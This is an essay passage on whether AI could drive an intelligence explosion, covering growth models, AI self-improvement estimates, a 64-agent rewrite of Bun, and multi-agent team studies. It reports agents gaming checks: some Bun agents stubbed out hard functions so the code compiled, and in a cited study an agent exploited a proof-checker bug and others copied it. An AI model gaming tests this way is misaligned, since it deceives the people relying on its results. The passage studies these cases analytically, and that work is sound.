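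Bloom and his coauthors admit that their measure is a convention, and that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. An intelligence explosion requires the percentage growth rate to rise, so that is the right question to ask about one. The criticism therefore weakens the claim about ideas more than the use of chips as a test. It is a stronger objection to the comparison across fields, because the paper measures medical progress in added years of life and crop yields in percentages, although both grew roughly in a straight line.

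Guzey and colleagues also try to reduce the factor of 18. Excluding the firms' research on things other than semiconductors lowers it to 8, an adjustment that Bloom and colleagues make themselves. If half of the remaining work went into products such as sensors and solar cells, it drops to 4. If the most talented engineers left for software, so that the average chip researcher had a quarter as many ideas, it drops to 1. And if firms became twice as slow with age, it drops below 1, which would mean that chip ideas got easier to find.

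The reduction to 8 is well supported, but the later steps are guesses, and Guzey and his coauthors themselves find it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. The guesses about talent and aging firms also matter less here than for the original paper. If they are right, ideas weren't getting harder to find, but a civilization that runs short of excellent engineers and has to rely on sluggish companies still needs more people for each doubling.

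A narrower objection is that chips are only one technology. Progress in vacuum tubes would have been a poor guide to progress in computing once transistors arrived. Bloom has said that individual fields obviously slow down and that the question is whether enough new ones appear. The evidence for the whole economy is meant to address this, but it relies on growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that increases in labor and capital don't explain. By this measure, the United States went slightly backward between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. The evidence that progress is getting harder is therefore weaker for the whole economy than for chips.

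### When improvement feeds on itself

Economists who study growth often use the equation

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, S^{\lambda} A^{\varphi}$$

Here $A$ is the stock of knowledge, $t$ is time, and $dA/dt$ is how fast knowledge grows. $S$ is research effort, such as the effective number of researchers. $\theta$ is a constant that sets the productivity of research. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much faster knowledge grows when more people work at once. It is 1 if twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries, and less than 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\varphi$ measures how existing knowledge affects further discovery. It is positive if existing knowledge helps, perhaps by providing better tools, and negative if the easy discoveries run out faster than the tools improve.

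Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the percentage growth rate, $\theta S^{\lambda} A^{\varphi - 1}$. If $\varphi$ is less than 1, this rate falls as knowledge accumulates unless effort rises to make up for it. When effort grows at a steady rate $n$, for example because the population does, growth in knowledge settles at

$$g = \frac{\lambda n}{1 - \varphi}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, $\varphi = 0.5$ and a population that grows by 1 percent a year, knowledge grows by 2 percent a year forever. This rate doesn't rise, even though every discovery helps with the next.

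The result is very different if knowledge itself produces researchers. Suppose $S$ is proportional to $A$, so that doubling knowledge also doubles research effort. The equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k A^{\lambda + \varphi}$$

where $k$ is another constant. If $\lambda + \varphi$ is greater than 1, the percentage growth rate rises with $A$, and growth outruns any exponential. The table starts knowledge at 1 in each case, with $\lambda = 1$, $\varphi = 0.5$ and an initial growth rate of 2 percent a year.

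| Years | Constant effort | Effort grows 1% a year | Effort proportional to knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 75 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 90 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |

In the last column, the first doubling takes 29 years, the second 21 and the third 15. The formula reaches infinity after 100 years, which no real quantity does. Genewein and colleagues expect limits to bend such a curve into an S shape well before then, though nobody knows at what level it would flatten. The columns look almost identical for the first 25 years.

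Growth can slow even when knowledge produces researchers. If $\lambda$ is only 0.3, the exponents add up to 0.8, and a growth rate that starts at 2 percent drops to about 1.4 percent after a century.

The chip figures give a rough value for $\varphi$. Effort grew by about 6.7 percent a year and density by 35 percent. If $\lambda = 1$, the formula for steady growth gives $1 - \varphi = 0.067/0.35$, so $\varphi$ is about 0.8. (Starting from the factor of 8 gives about 0.86.) Old knowledge, including better design software, therefore helped chip designers a great deal, but keeping up the pace still required more designers. With these values, $\lambda + \varphi$ is about 1.8, far above 1, so the equation predicts that growth would have exploded if each doubling of density had also doubled the number of chip designers. The industry's profits paid for only enough new designers to keep growth steady.

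This suggests an answer to Grace. Organizations and civilizations do improve themselves, but their improvements produce very few additional minds to make the next ones. For example, if the drug from the reading group's discussion made every researcher twice as productive, then with $\lambda = 1$ and $\varphi = 0.5$ growth would jump from 2 percent to 4, then drift back to 2 instead of continuing to accelerate. Knowledge would end up four times as high as it would have been without the drug.

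Civilization may once have had the feedback loop that an intelligence explosion needs. The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that for most of history better technology fed more people, who in turn had more ideas. World population growth did accelerate over thousands of years, peaking at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s. Since then, richer families have tended to have fewer children, and growth has slowed. On this account, civilization did have a kind of explosion, but it was slow because each round required raising a new generation.

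### What people cannot change quickly

Even a rich organization has few ways to speed up its members' thinking. It can give an engineer faster software, but her brain works at about the same speed as her grandmother's did. She needs at least two decades of education before she can do original research, so a field that suddenly needs ten times as many experts has to wait for them or recruit them from elsewhere. When she retires, her employer keeps her notes and perhaps a few people she taught, but cannot copy her skill.

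Societies have mostly increased research effort by moving people into research from other work, and that can't go on forever. Suppose 1 percent of workers do research today. If their number doubles every 13 years and the workforce stays the same size, every worker will be a researcher in about 86 years. Reforms like those at the Indian mills can make existing staff more productive, but they don't add staff.

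Software is less constrained by these limits. Genewein and colleagues note that more computing power can make an AI think faster, and that its owner can copy it without loss, including everything it has learned. They estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by at least a factor of four each year because hardware improves and programs become more efficient. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, whereas the cost of employing a physicist doesn't fall in a comparable way. If AI systems can do research, $S$ could therefore grow with $A$, as it did for early farmers, but without the delay of raising children.

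### Has AI research closed the loop?

I. J. Good thought that once machines could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this is not certain, because even fully automated research may slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, as in the example where the exponents add up to 0.8. They look for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up even if the number of human researchers and computing power stay the same.

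Their model uses the same growth equation, written with $1 - \beta$ in place of $\varphi$. $A$ is now algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given level. They measure a system's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. On their figures, efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. For AI to keep progress going by itself, those 7 points would have to triple research effort, an increase of roughly 15 percent per point.

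They estimate that each point has added about 9 percent. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. They assume that the older model gave engineers no help and use an Anthropic staff survey from April 2026 that reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Since

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

each point was worth about 9 percent. Seven such points would make research effort only about 1.8 times as large. By this estimate the loop exists but isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

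The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. The fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. METR, a research group that measures AI abilities and employs two of the paper's nine authors, surveyed technical workers in 2026, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a doubling would mean only about 4 percent per point. Engineers also do only part of the research, so making them faster speeds up research as a whole by less.

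But 9 percent is an average. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those was worth 19 percent, which is above the threshold. The threshold is just as uncertain. One estimate in the paper has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. A tenfold gain would add about 15 points, which at 9 percent each would almost quadruple research effort, more than the tripling required. The loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, but we can't rule it out from these numbers.

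The developers' own reports mostly point toward a stronger loop. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also says Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

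None of these is an independent measurement, and none measures research progress. An engineer can merge more code without learning anything new. A share that grew 100-fold must have started at 1 percent or less, and it measures OpenAI's spending on AI labor rather than the results of that spending. In the companies' technical reports, the models generally optimize programs better than people given 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging.

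Fast progress wouldn't by itself show that AI improvement had become self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a reproduction number for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above 1, small improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next, and below 1 they fade. In a simple case, each improvement leads to another 0.9 times as large. The improvements eventually add up to ten times the first, so progress could be rapid for a while even though the effect dies out. If each improvement instead leads to one 1.1 times as large, the effect keeps growing, but after five generations the latest improvement is only 1.6 times the size of the first. The process can therefore become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate.

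Even a self-sustaining loop may not last. Suppose training an AI has two stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. If they cut the computing power that stage needs to a hundredth, the total falls by almost half, and further improvements to that stage can save little more. Cunningham and his coauthors expect this to cause growth spurts that end when AI runs out of things it is good at improving. AI may also become much better at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as speeding up programs, while improving more slowly at most economically useful work.

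Computing power is probably the most serious bottleneck. Evidence suggests that many better algorithms bring their full benefit only in larger training runs, so they might help little without more chips. AI that improves AI would therefore still depend on the chip industry, which has needed ever more researchers for each doubling. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 each year, while investment in AI hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5. If investment kept growing at that rate, $100 billion of yearly spending would become more than $900 trillion in ten years, several times current annual world output. Well before then, AI would have to make the economy grow enormously faster, or its developers would have to make progress with far fewer new chips.

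## Groups of AI agents as a new kind of collective

The chip industry had to keep adding engineers to maintain its pace, but the owner of an AI system can start more workers in minutes if there is computing power to run them. In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used up to 64 AI agents at a time, all running Anthropic's model Claude, to translate Bun, a tool for running and testing JavaScript programs, from one programming language into another. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the job took 11 days.

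Bun was 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig. Programmers using Zig must release memory themselves when the program no longer needs it, and Bun's programmers sometimes forgot to or did it twice, which caused leaks and crashes. The language Rust prevents many of these mistakes, so Sumner wanted Bun rewritten in Rust.

### How the agents divided and checked the work

Sumner spent about three hours working out a translation guide with Claude. Agents then went through the code and listed how long each piece of data should stay in memory. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

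The project ran on about 50 workflows, which are programs that hand out tasks to agents and collect the results. In a typical loop, one agent translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the new code without the translator's reasoning and were instructed to assume it was wrong. Sixteen loops ran at a time. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, or about 20 per agent.

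None of the new code worked at first. Compiling it (turning it into a program that runs) produced about 16,000 errors, which the workflow divided among the 64 agents by section of the program. Once Bun ran, other workflows divided up the failed tests in the same way. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.

Sumner made the two main decisions, to translate everything at once and to keep the old design. For most of the 11 days he read the agents' output. When something went wrong, he changed their instructions instead of fixing the code himself. Two minutes into the full run, agents who shared a set of files began wiping out one another's unsaved work, so he banned the commands that did this. Later he asked them to make the program compile, and some replaced difficult functions with empty ones. He told the reviewers to reject any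 workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. Before he accepted the new version, he checked that the tests were really running.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Nobody ran that comparison, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. He has some basis for the estimate, since he wrote the first version of Bun alone in a year. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

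If he is right, the agents finished about 33 times sooner than the engineers would have, mostly because there were many agents and they worked day and night. If all 64 had worked without a break for 11 days, they would have put in about 16,900 hours, whereas three engineers put in about 5,400 hours a year. An hour of an agent's time therefore achieved roughly a third as much as an hour of an engineer's, or somewhat more, because fewer than 64 agents were running for part of the time.

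The translation broke 19 things that had worked before, and Bun's team has since fixed them all. The new version also fixes 128 older bugs. Anthropic has used it in its coding agent, Claude Code, since June. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code.

### Why this job suited a crowd

The old program left the agents almost no design decisions to make. It already defined how the files connected, much as an interface at Boeing defined how a hinge attached to a wing, so an agent could translate one file without consulting the agents working on the others.

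The agents could also check their work. Bun's programmers had written its tests in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests ran on both the original and the translation. Willison calls this a crucial enabling factor. On one version of Linux, the tests make almost 1.4 million checks. An agent with a correct translation could therefore show that it was correct, just as Laughlin's students could show that they had cracked the letter code.

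The agents had more trouble with problems that weren't visible in any single file. Sumner wanted to divide the Rust version into about 100 parts that could compile separately, which is impossible if the parts depend on one another in a circle. An agent working on one file couldn't see these circular dependencies, so he had to run one workflow to decide where all the affected code should go and another to move it.

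Some mistakes also got past both the reviewers and the tests. In Zig, a certain kind of internal check runs in every version of a program, but Rust removes the most similar-looking command from the version that users get. One of these checks also added a file to a list, so after the translation the released program stopped adding the file.

The stages also had to happen in order. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days and fixing the compiler errors about 12 hours. Most of the remaining time went into tests and cleanup. By Amdahl's law, doubling the number of agents would not have halved the 11 days. Much less of the work would be easy to divide if a company were inventing something like Bun, with no old version to copy and no tests to pass.

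### What changes when the members are software

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence that grow with more computing power. AI systems can take in and produce information faster, think faster, and hold more in working memory. They can move from one computer to another, be copied exactly, and share what they learn in far more detail than people can.

An AI agent can be copied exactly, so the cost of training it can be spread across all its copies. Its owner could put one agent through many lifetimes of simulated experience in a specialty, start thousands of copies when there is demand, and stop them afterward without losing anything. Yudkowsky's objection that companies inherit too little from earlier companies to evolve doesn't apply to a group whose members are exact copies.

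A group of agents may also need fewer managers, and so avoid losing facts as they pass from one manager to another, as happened in the hypothetical Boeing hierarchy. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee. But if 1,000 agents each write a page an hour for all the others, every agent has to read 999 pages an hour. Today's models can take in several books in seconds, but they can still overlook an important page.

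Copies can even merge what they have learned. A model's behavior depends on a long list of numbers, its weights, which we can write as $\theta$. Suppose $N$ copies start with the same weights, and each uses its own experience to calculate a correction $g_i$ that would reduce its errors. The owner can apply the average correction to all of them:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

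where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Every copy then has some of the benefit of all $N$ experiences. People have nothing like this, since a colleague's experience reaches them only through words and demonstrations. The method works best among near-identical members, and Genewein and colleagues warn that records of another agent's actions don't always teach an agent what its own actions would cause. Sumner's agents didn't merge anything. They shared what they knew through files and written guides.

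Groups of AI agents are easier to change than human organizations. When Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions, the change applied immediately to every later reviewer. The Indian mills, by contrast, lost some of their new practices when managers left.

Like the forecasting bots, copies of the same model probably share blind spots. If each of two reviewers misses a fifth of all bugs, 4 percent get past both when their misses are independent, but 20 percent do when they miss the same ones. Giving the copies different information helps to some extent. One reviewer on the Bun project noticed that the new code relied on another program to close a connection later but released the connection's memory immediately. The translator, which ran on the same model, had missed this. Sumner doesn't report how often the two reviewers overlooked the same bug, so it's unclear how much the second one helped.

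### When a team of agents beats one

One success with a carefully chosen job is weak evidence about teams in general. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It tested four kinds of team: one whose members worked separately, one whose members debated, one directed by a manager, and one that combined a manager with direct discussion. That made 260 combinations of model, tasks and arrangement. Each team had the same tools and total computing budget as a single agent.

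| Tasks | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | +6% | −11% |
| Computer administration | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

(Each figure is the change in the average success rate compared with a single agent.)

In the financial tasks, agents could look into company filings, news and other sources at the same time. The Minecraft tasks were short chains of steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A team with a manager assigned one agent to research the recipe, a second to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall. Because the computing budget was fixed, every message left less computing for the task.

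Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. A single agent succeeded in 57 percent of the Minecraft tasks and 35 percent of the financial ones, so the two sets of tasks differ in difficulty as well as in how easily they can be divided. Office work doesn't fit the rule well, since a single agent succeeded 63 percent of the time and the best teams still did slightly better. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may waste less effort on coordination.

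The fixed budget is a strict test, because people usually add agents to use more computing power. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how best to use a larger computing budget. They chose 12 long tasks, such as speeding up programs and writing computer-checkable mathematical proofs. Each agent had 12 hours and could score its own attempts automatically. Members of a team shared a forum but had no manager.

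Wang and colleagues compared different ways of organizing 100 AI agents, judging each by its best result. Ten separate teams of ten beat 100 agents each working alone on 10 of the 12 tasks. The ten teams also beat a single team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent on all four tasks where the researchers tested a team that large.

A simple model explains much of this. If attempts have an average score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the scores are roughly normal, the expected best of $N$ attempts is

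$$\mu + a_N\,\sigma$$

where $a_1 = 0$, $a_{10} \approx 1.54$ and $a_{100} \approx 2.51$. On a task about classifying items in a network, lone agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten should score about 92. Cooperation raised the average by more than the smaller number of attempts cost. A single team of 100 gets only one attempt, so it has to rely entirely on its average, and on all four tasks that average was lower for teams of 100 than for teams of 64.

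Large teams seem to do worse partly because their members copy one another. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads a good idea quickly but leaves fewer agents to look for a better one. Similarly, Krush's growing influence over the World Team made its votes less independent. But the evidence on large teams is thin. Wang and colleagues ran only one to five teams of each size above ten, and the forum's index showed the largest teams only new and unread posts.

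On the hardest mathematical task, teams of ten scored 23.2 out of 100 on average, while the best of 100 lone agents would be expected to score 19.0. This is some of the clearest evidence that a group of AI agents can produce better work than its members do alone. The result depended on automatic scoring, which let any member prove that a solution was better. Without it, a team may settle for a compromise worse than what its best member could do, as teams of agents did in a 2026 study by Aneesh Pappu and others that Wang and colleagues cite.

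The experiment also bears on Grace's point that a fast mind can probably do anything a comparable group can. When an agent worked on the network task for 12 hours instead of 6, which is like doubling its speed, its average rose only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for 6 hours raised the average by 5.4 points. The agents apparently tended to get stuck on one approach, though a fast mind could in principle try two in turn. Wang and colleagues varied the hours only on this task.

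The two studies got different results with managers. Teams with a manager did best on Kim's financial tasks, but Wang and colleagues' teams did worse than lone agents on all three reported tasks when a manager was added. Their workers could communicate only through the manager and had to wait for it. They could also score their own work, so they had less need for a manager to catch their errors. A manager may be worth the delay mainly where no automatic check exists.

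### From teams to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues think that groups of human-level AI agents could become a superintelligence in more than one way. The agents might form an automated corporation, which would be a group agent in List and Pettit's sense, or trade services in a market where prices and auctions direct the work and nobody is in charge. Such a group could also improve itself. If specialization saves computing, the group can use the savings to run more agents, which allows finer specialization, so the $S$ in the growth equation rises along with $A$. To illustrate the benefits of specialization, they observe that Einstein couldn't have derived general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt for his food.

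Nenad Tomašev and colleagues have proposed that general intelligence could first appear across many specialized agents, none of which has it alone. A question about an import business might go to one agent that specializes in tax law, another that reads shipping records and a third that builds financial models. If general intelligence arrives this way, developers who test each agent separately won't notice it. Wang and colleagues make the related point that a safety test of one agent can understate what a group could do. On a task about attacking a web browser, lone agents averaged 3.75 out of 16, while teams of ten averaged 5.40.

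This proposal's weak point is that today's agents are rarely specialists. Genewein and colleagues note that most are the same general model with different instructions, and that their gains often come from working in parallel. The members of Wang's teams all ran the same model and still did better together, so a group may not need specialists to outperform its members. But these experiments don't test a patchwork of narrow agents, which is a different kind of system.

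Genewein and colleagues name seven frictions that could slow progress toward superintelligence:

- Developers may run out of good training data.
- They may be unable to pay for enough chips and energy.
- Present kinds of neural network may turn out to be inadequate.
- AI research may keep getting harder.
- AI systems may be unable to form new concepts.
- Nobody may be able to measure superhuman performance well enough to improve it.
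- Governments or the public may deliberately slow AI down.

A model trained only on texts from before Newton would probably never arrive at general relativity, however many tokens it had read, because it would lack ideas such as calculus and universal gravitation. Genewein and colleagues reply that even if individual AI systems stopped near the human level, large groups of them might not. That seems right for work that can be divided among many agents, but it is less convincing for discoveries that need a new idea. If a model lacks the idea, so do a thousand copies of it, and they would have to get it from experiments that take time to run.

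Being able to measure results matters at least as much. The Bun agents had tests and Wang's agents had a scorer, so both groups could tell good work from bad without asking a person. Nobody has an automatic scorer for corporate strategy or a new theory of physics.

### Has every intelligence explosion been social?

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that expecting one gigantic mind is almost certainly a mistake. They use "intelligence explosion" loosely to mean any great leap in what minds can do, and claim that every earlier one created a new social unit instead of a better individual brain. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions do what no member understood. A Sumerian scribe who recorded grain deliveries,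 for example, didn't understand what his accounts did for the economy. Language models learned from the writing this history produced, so Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people and AI agents working together.

Their most surprising evidence comes from single models. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote, examined these chains in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The text often resembled a conversation in which different voices asked questions, took opposing views and reconciled them. These voices differed from one another in personality and expertise more than those in models not trained to reason this way. Evans and colleagues report that strengthening the conversational pattern made the models more accurate, and that models developed it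 when their training rewarded only correct answers.

Models learn from human writing, which is full of arguments and dialogue, so it isn't surprising that they produce both. The accuracy result matters more, because it suggests that the dialogue helps the models answer correctly. However, all the voices belong to one model that one company can own and run. If a single system can generate a useful debate on its own, a developer may not need many separate systems to get the same benefits.

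The historical evidence for the argument is also mixed. The brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size over the last few million years, which looks like a physical improvement in individuals, even if social life helped cause it. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues found that diet predicted primate brain size better than group size did.

Even if every past leap was social, future systems could still merge into one. Evans and colleagues compare AI to the major transitions in evolution, a term from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. One of these transitions produced animals from cells whose ancestors had lived separately. The cells in a human body still specialize and exchange signals, but they mostly serve one organism, and the body usually suppresses or kills those that don't. The comparison therefore fits a merger as well as it fits a lasting society.

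Genewein and colleagues think AI agents could be very diverse and trade with one another, or could form enormous collectives of nearly identical agents that share everything they learn. A collective of the second kind would think through exchanges among its members but still act as one power, just as an army's planning staff may argue for weeks before the army carries out a single plan. For everyone outside, the important question is whether separate parties control the agents and can refuse to cooperate. We can't answer that from the history of language and writing.

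Evans and colleagues want developers to put as much effort into building institutions for agents as into building the agents themselves. Like a court, each institution would have defined roles and rules that stay the same no matter who fills the roles. They suggest, for example, that a labor department's AI could audit a company's hiring software. These proposals are worth considering whether or not a single dominant system is possible. But they also complain that fear of such a system leads to policies against a technology that may never exist, and this complaint depends on their being right to doubt that it will.

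### Do copies share a goal?

Yudkowsky's contrast between corporations and a paperclip maximizer relied partly on the idea that copies of one AI could cooperate perfectly. Copies lack many things that divide employees, such as their own families, careers and bonuses. Their shared training may give them similar tendencies, but different instructions and experiences can still lead them to act differently.

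Sumner observed that the Claude that writes code tries to get it accepted, while the Claude that reviews code tries to find something wrong with it. Their different roles put them in conflict even though they had the same training. Even agents with the same task interfered with each other when they erased one another's work. Wang's agents, by contrast, agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed. That agreement comes from watching the others, so agents can agree on a mistake as easily as on a good idea.

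Small differences between copies matter more in a large group. If each of 64 independent copies has a 5 percent chance of trying to cheat on a task, the chance that at least one tries is about 96 percent. If the copies share a forum, the others can soon learn its method.

Genewein and colleagues describe a case study by Paglieri and others (2026) in which agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. But other agents objected without being told to. They pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott. In its August 2026 investigation of a real incident, METR likewise found that only some of the agents involved joined in a common action.

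Paglieri and his coauthors think the whistleblowers could have stopped the cheating if they had been able to punish it or reach the experimenters. This resembles the restraint that Yudkowsky saw in corporations, whose staff may refuse to take part in something terrible. It would be less dependable in a group of agents. A manager who replaces a conscientious employee has to find someone willing to do the work, whereas the owner of the agents can rewrite their instructions and restart with copies that may not object.
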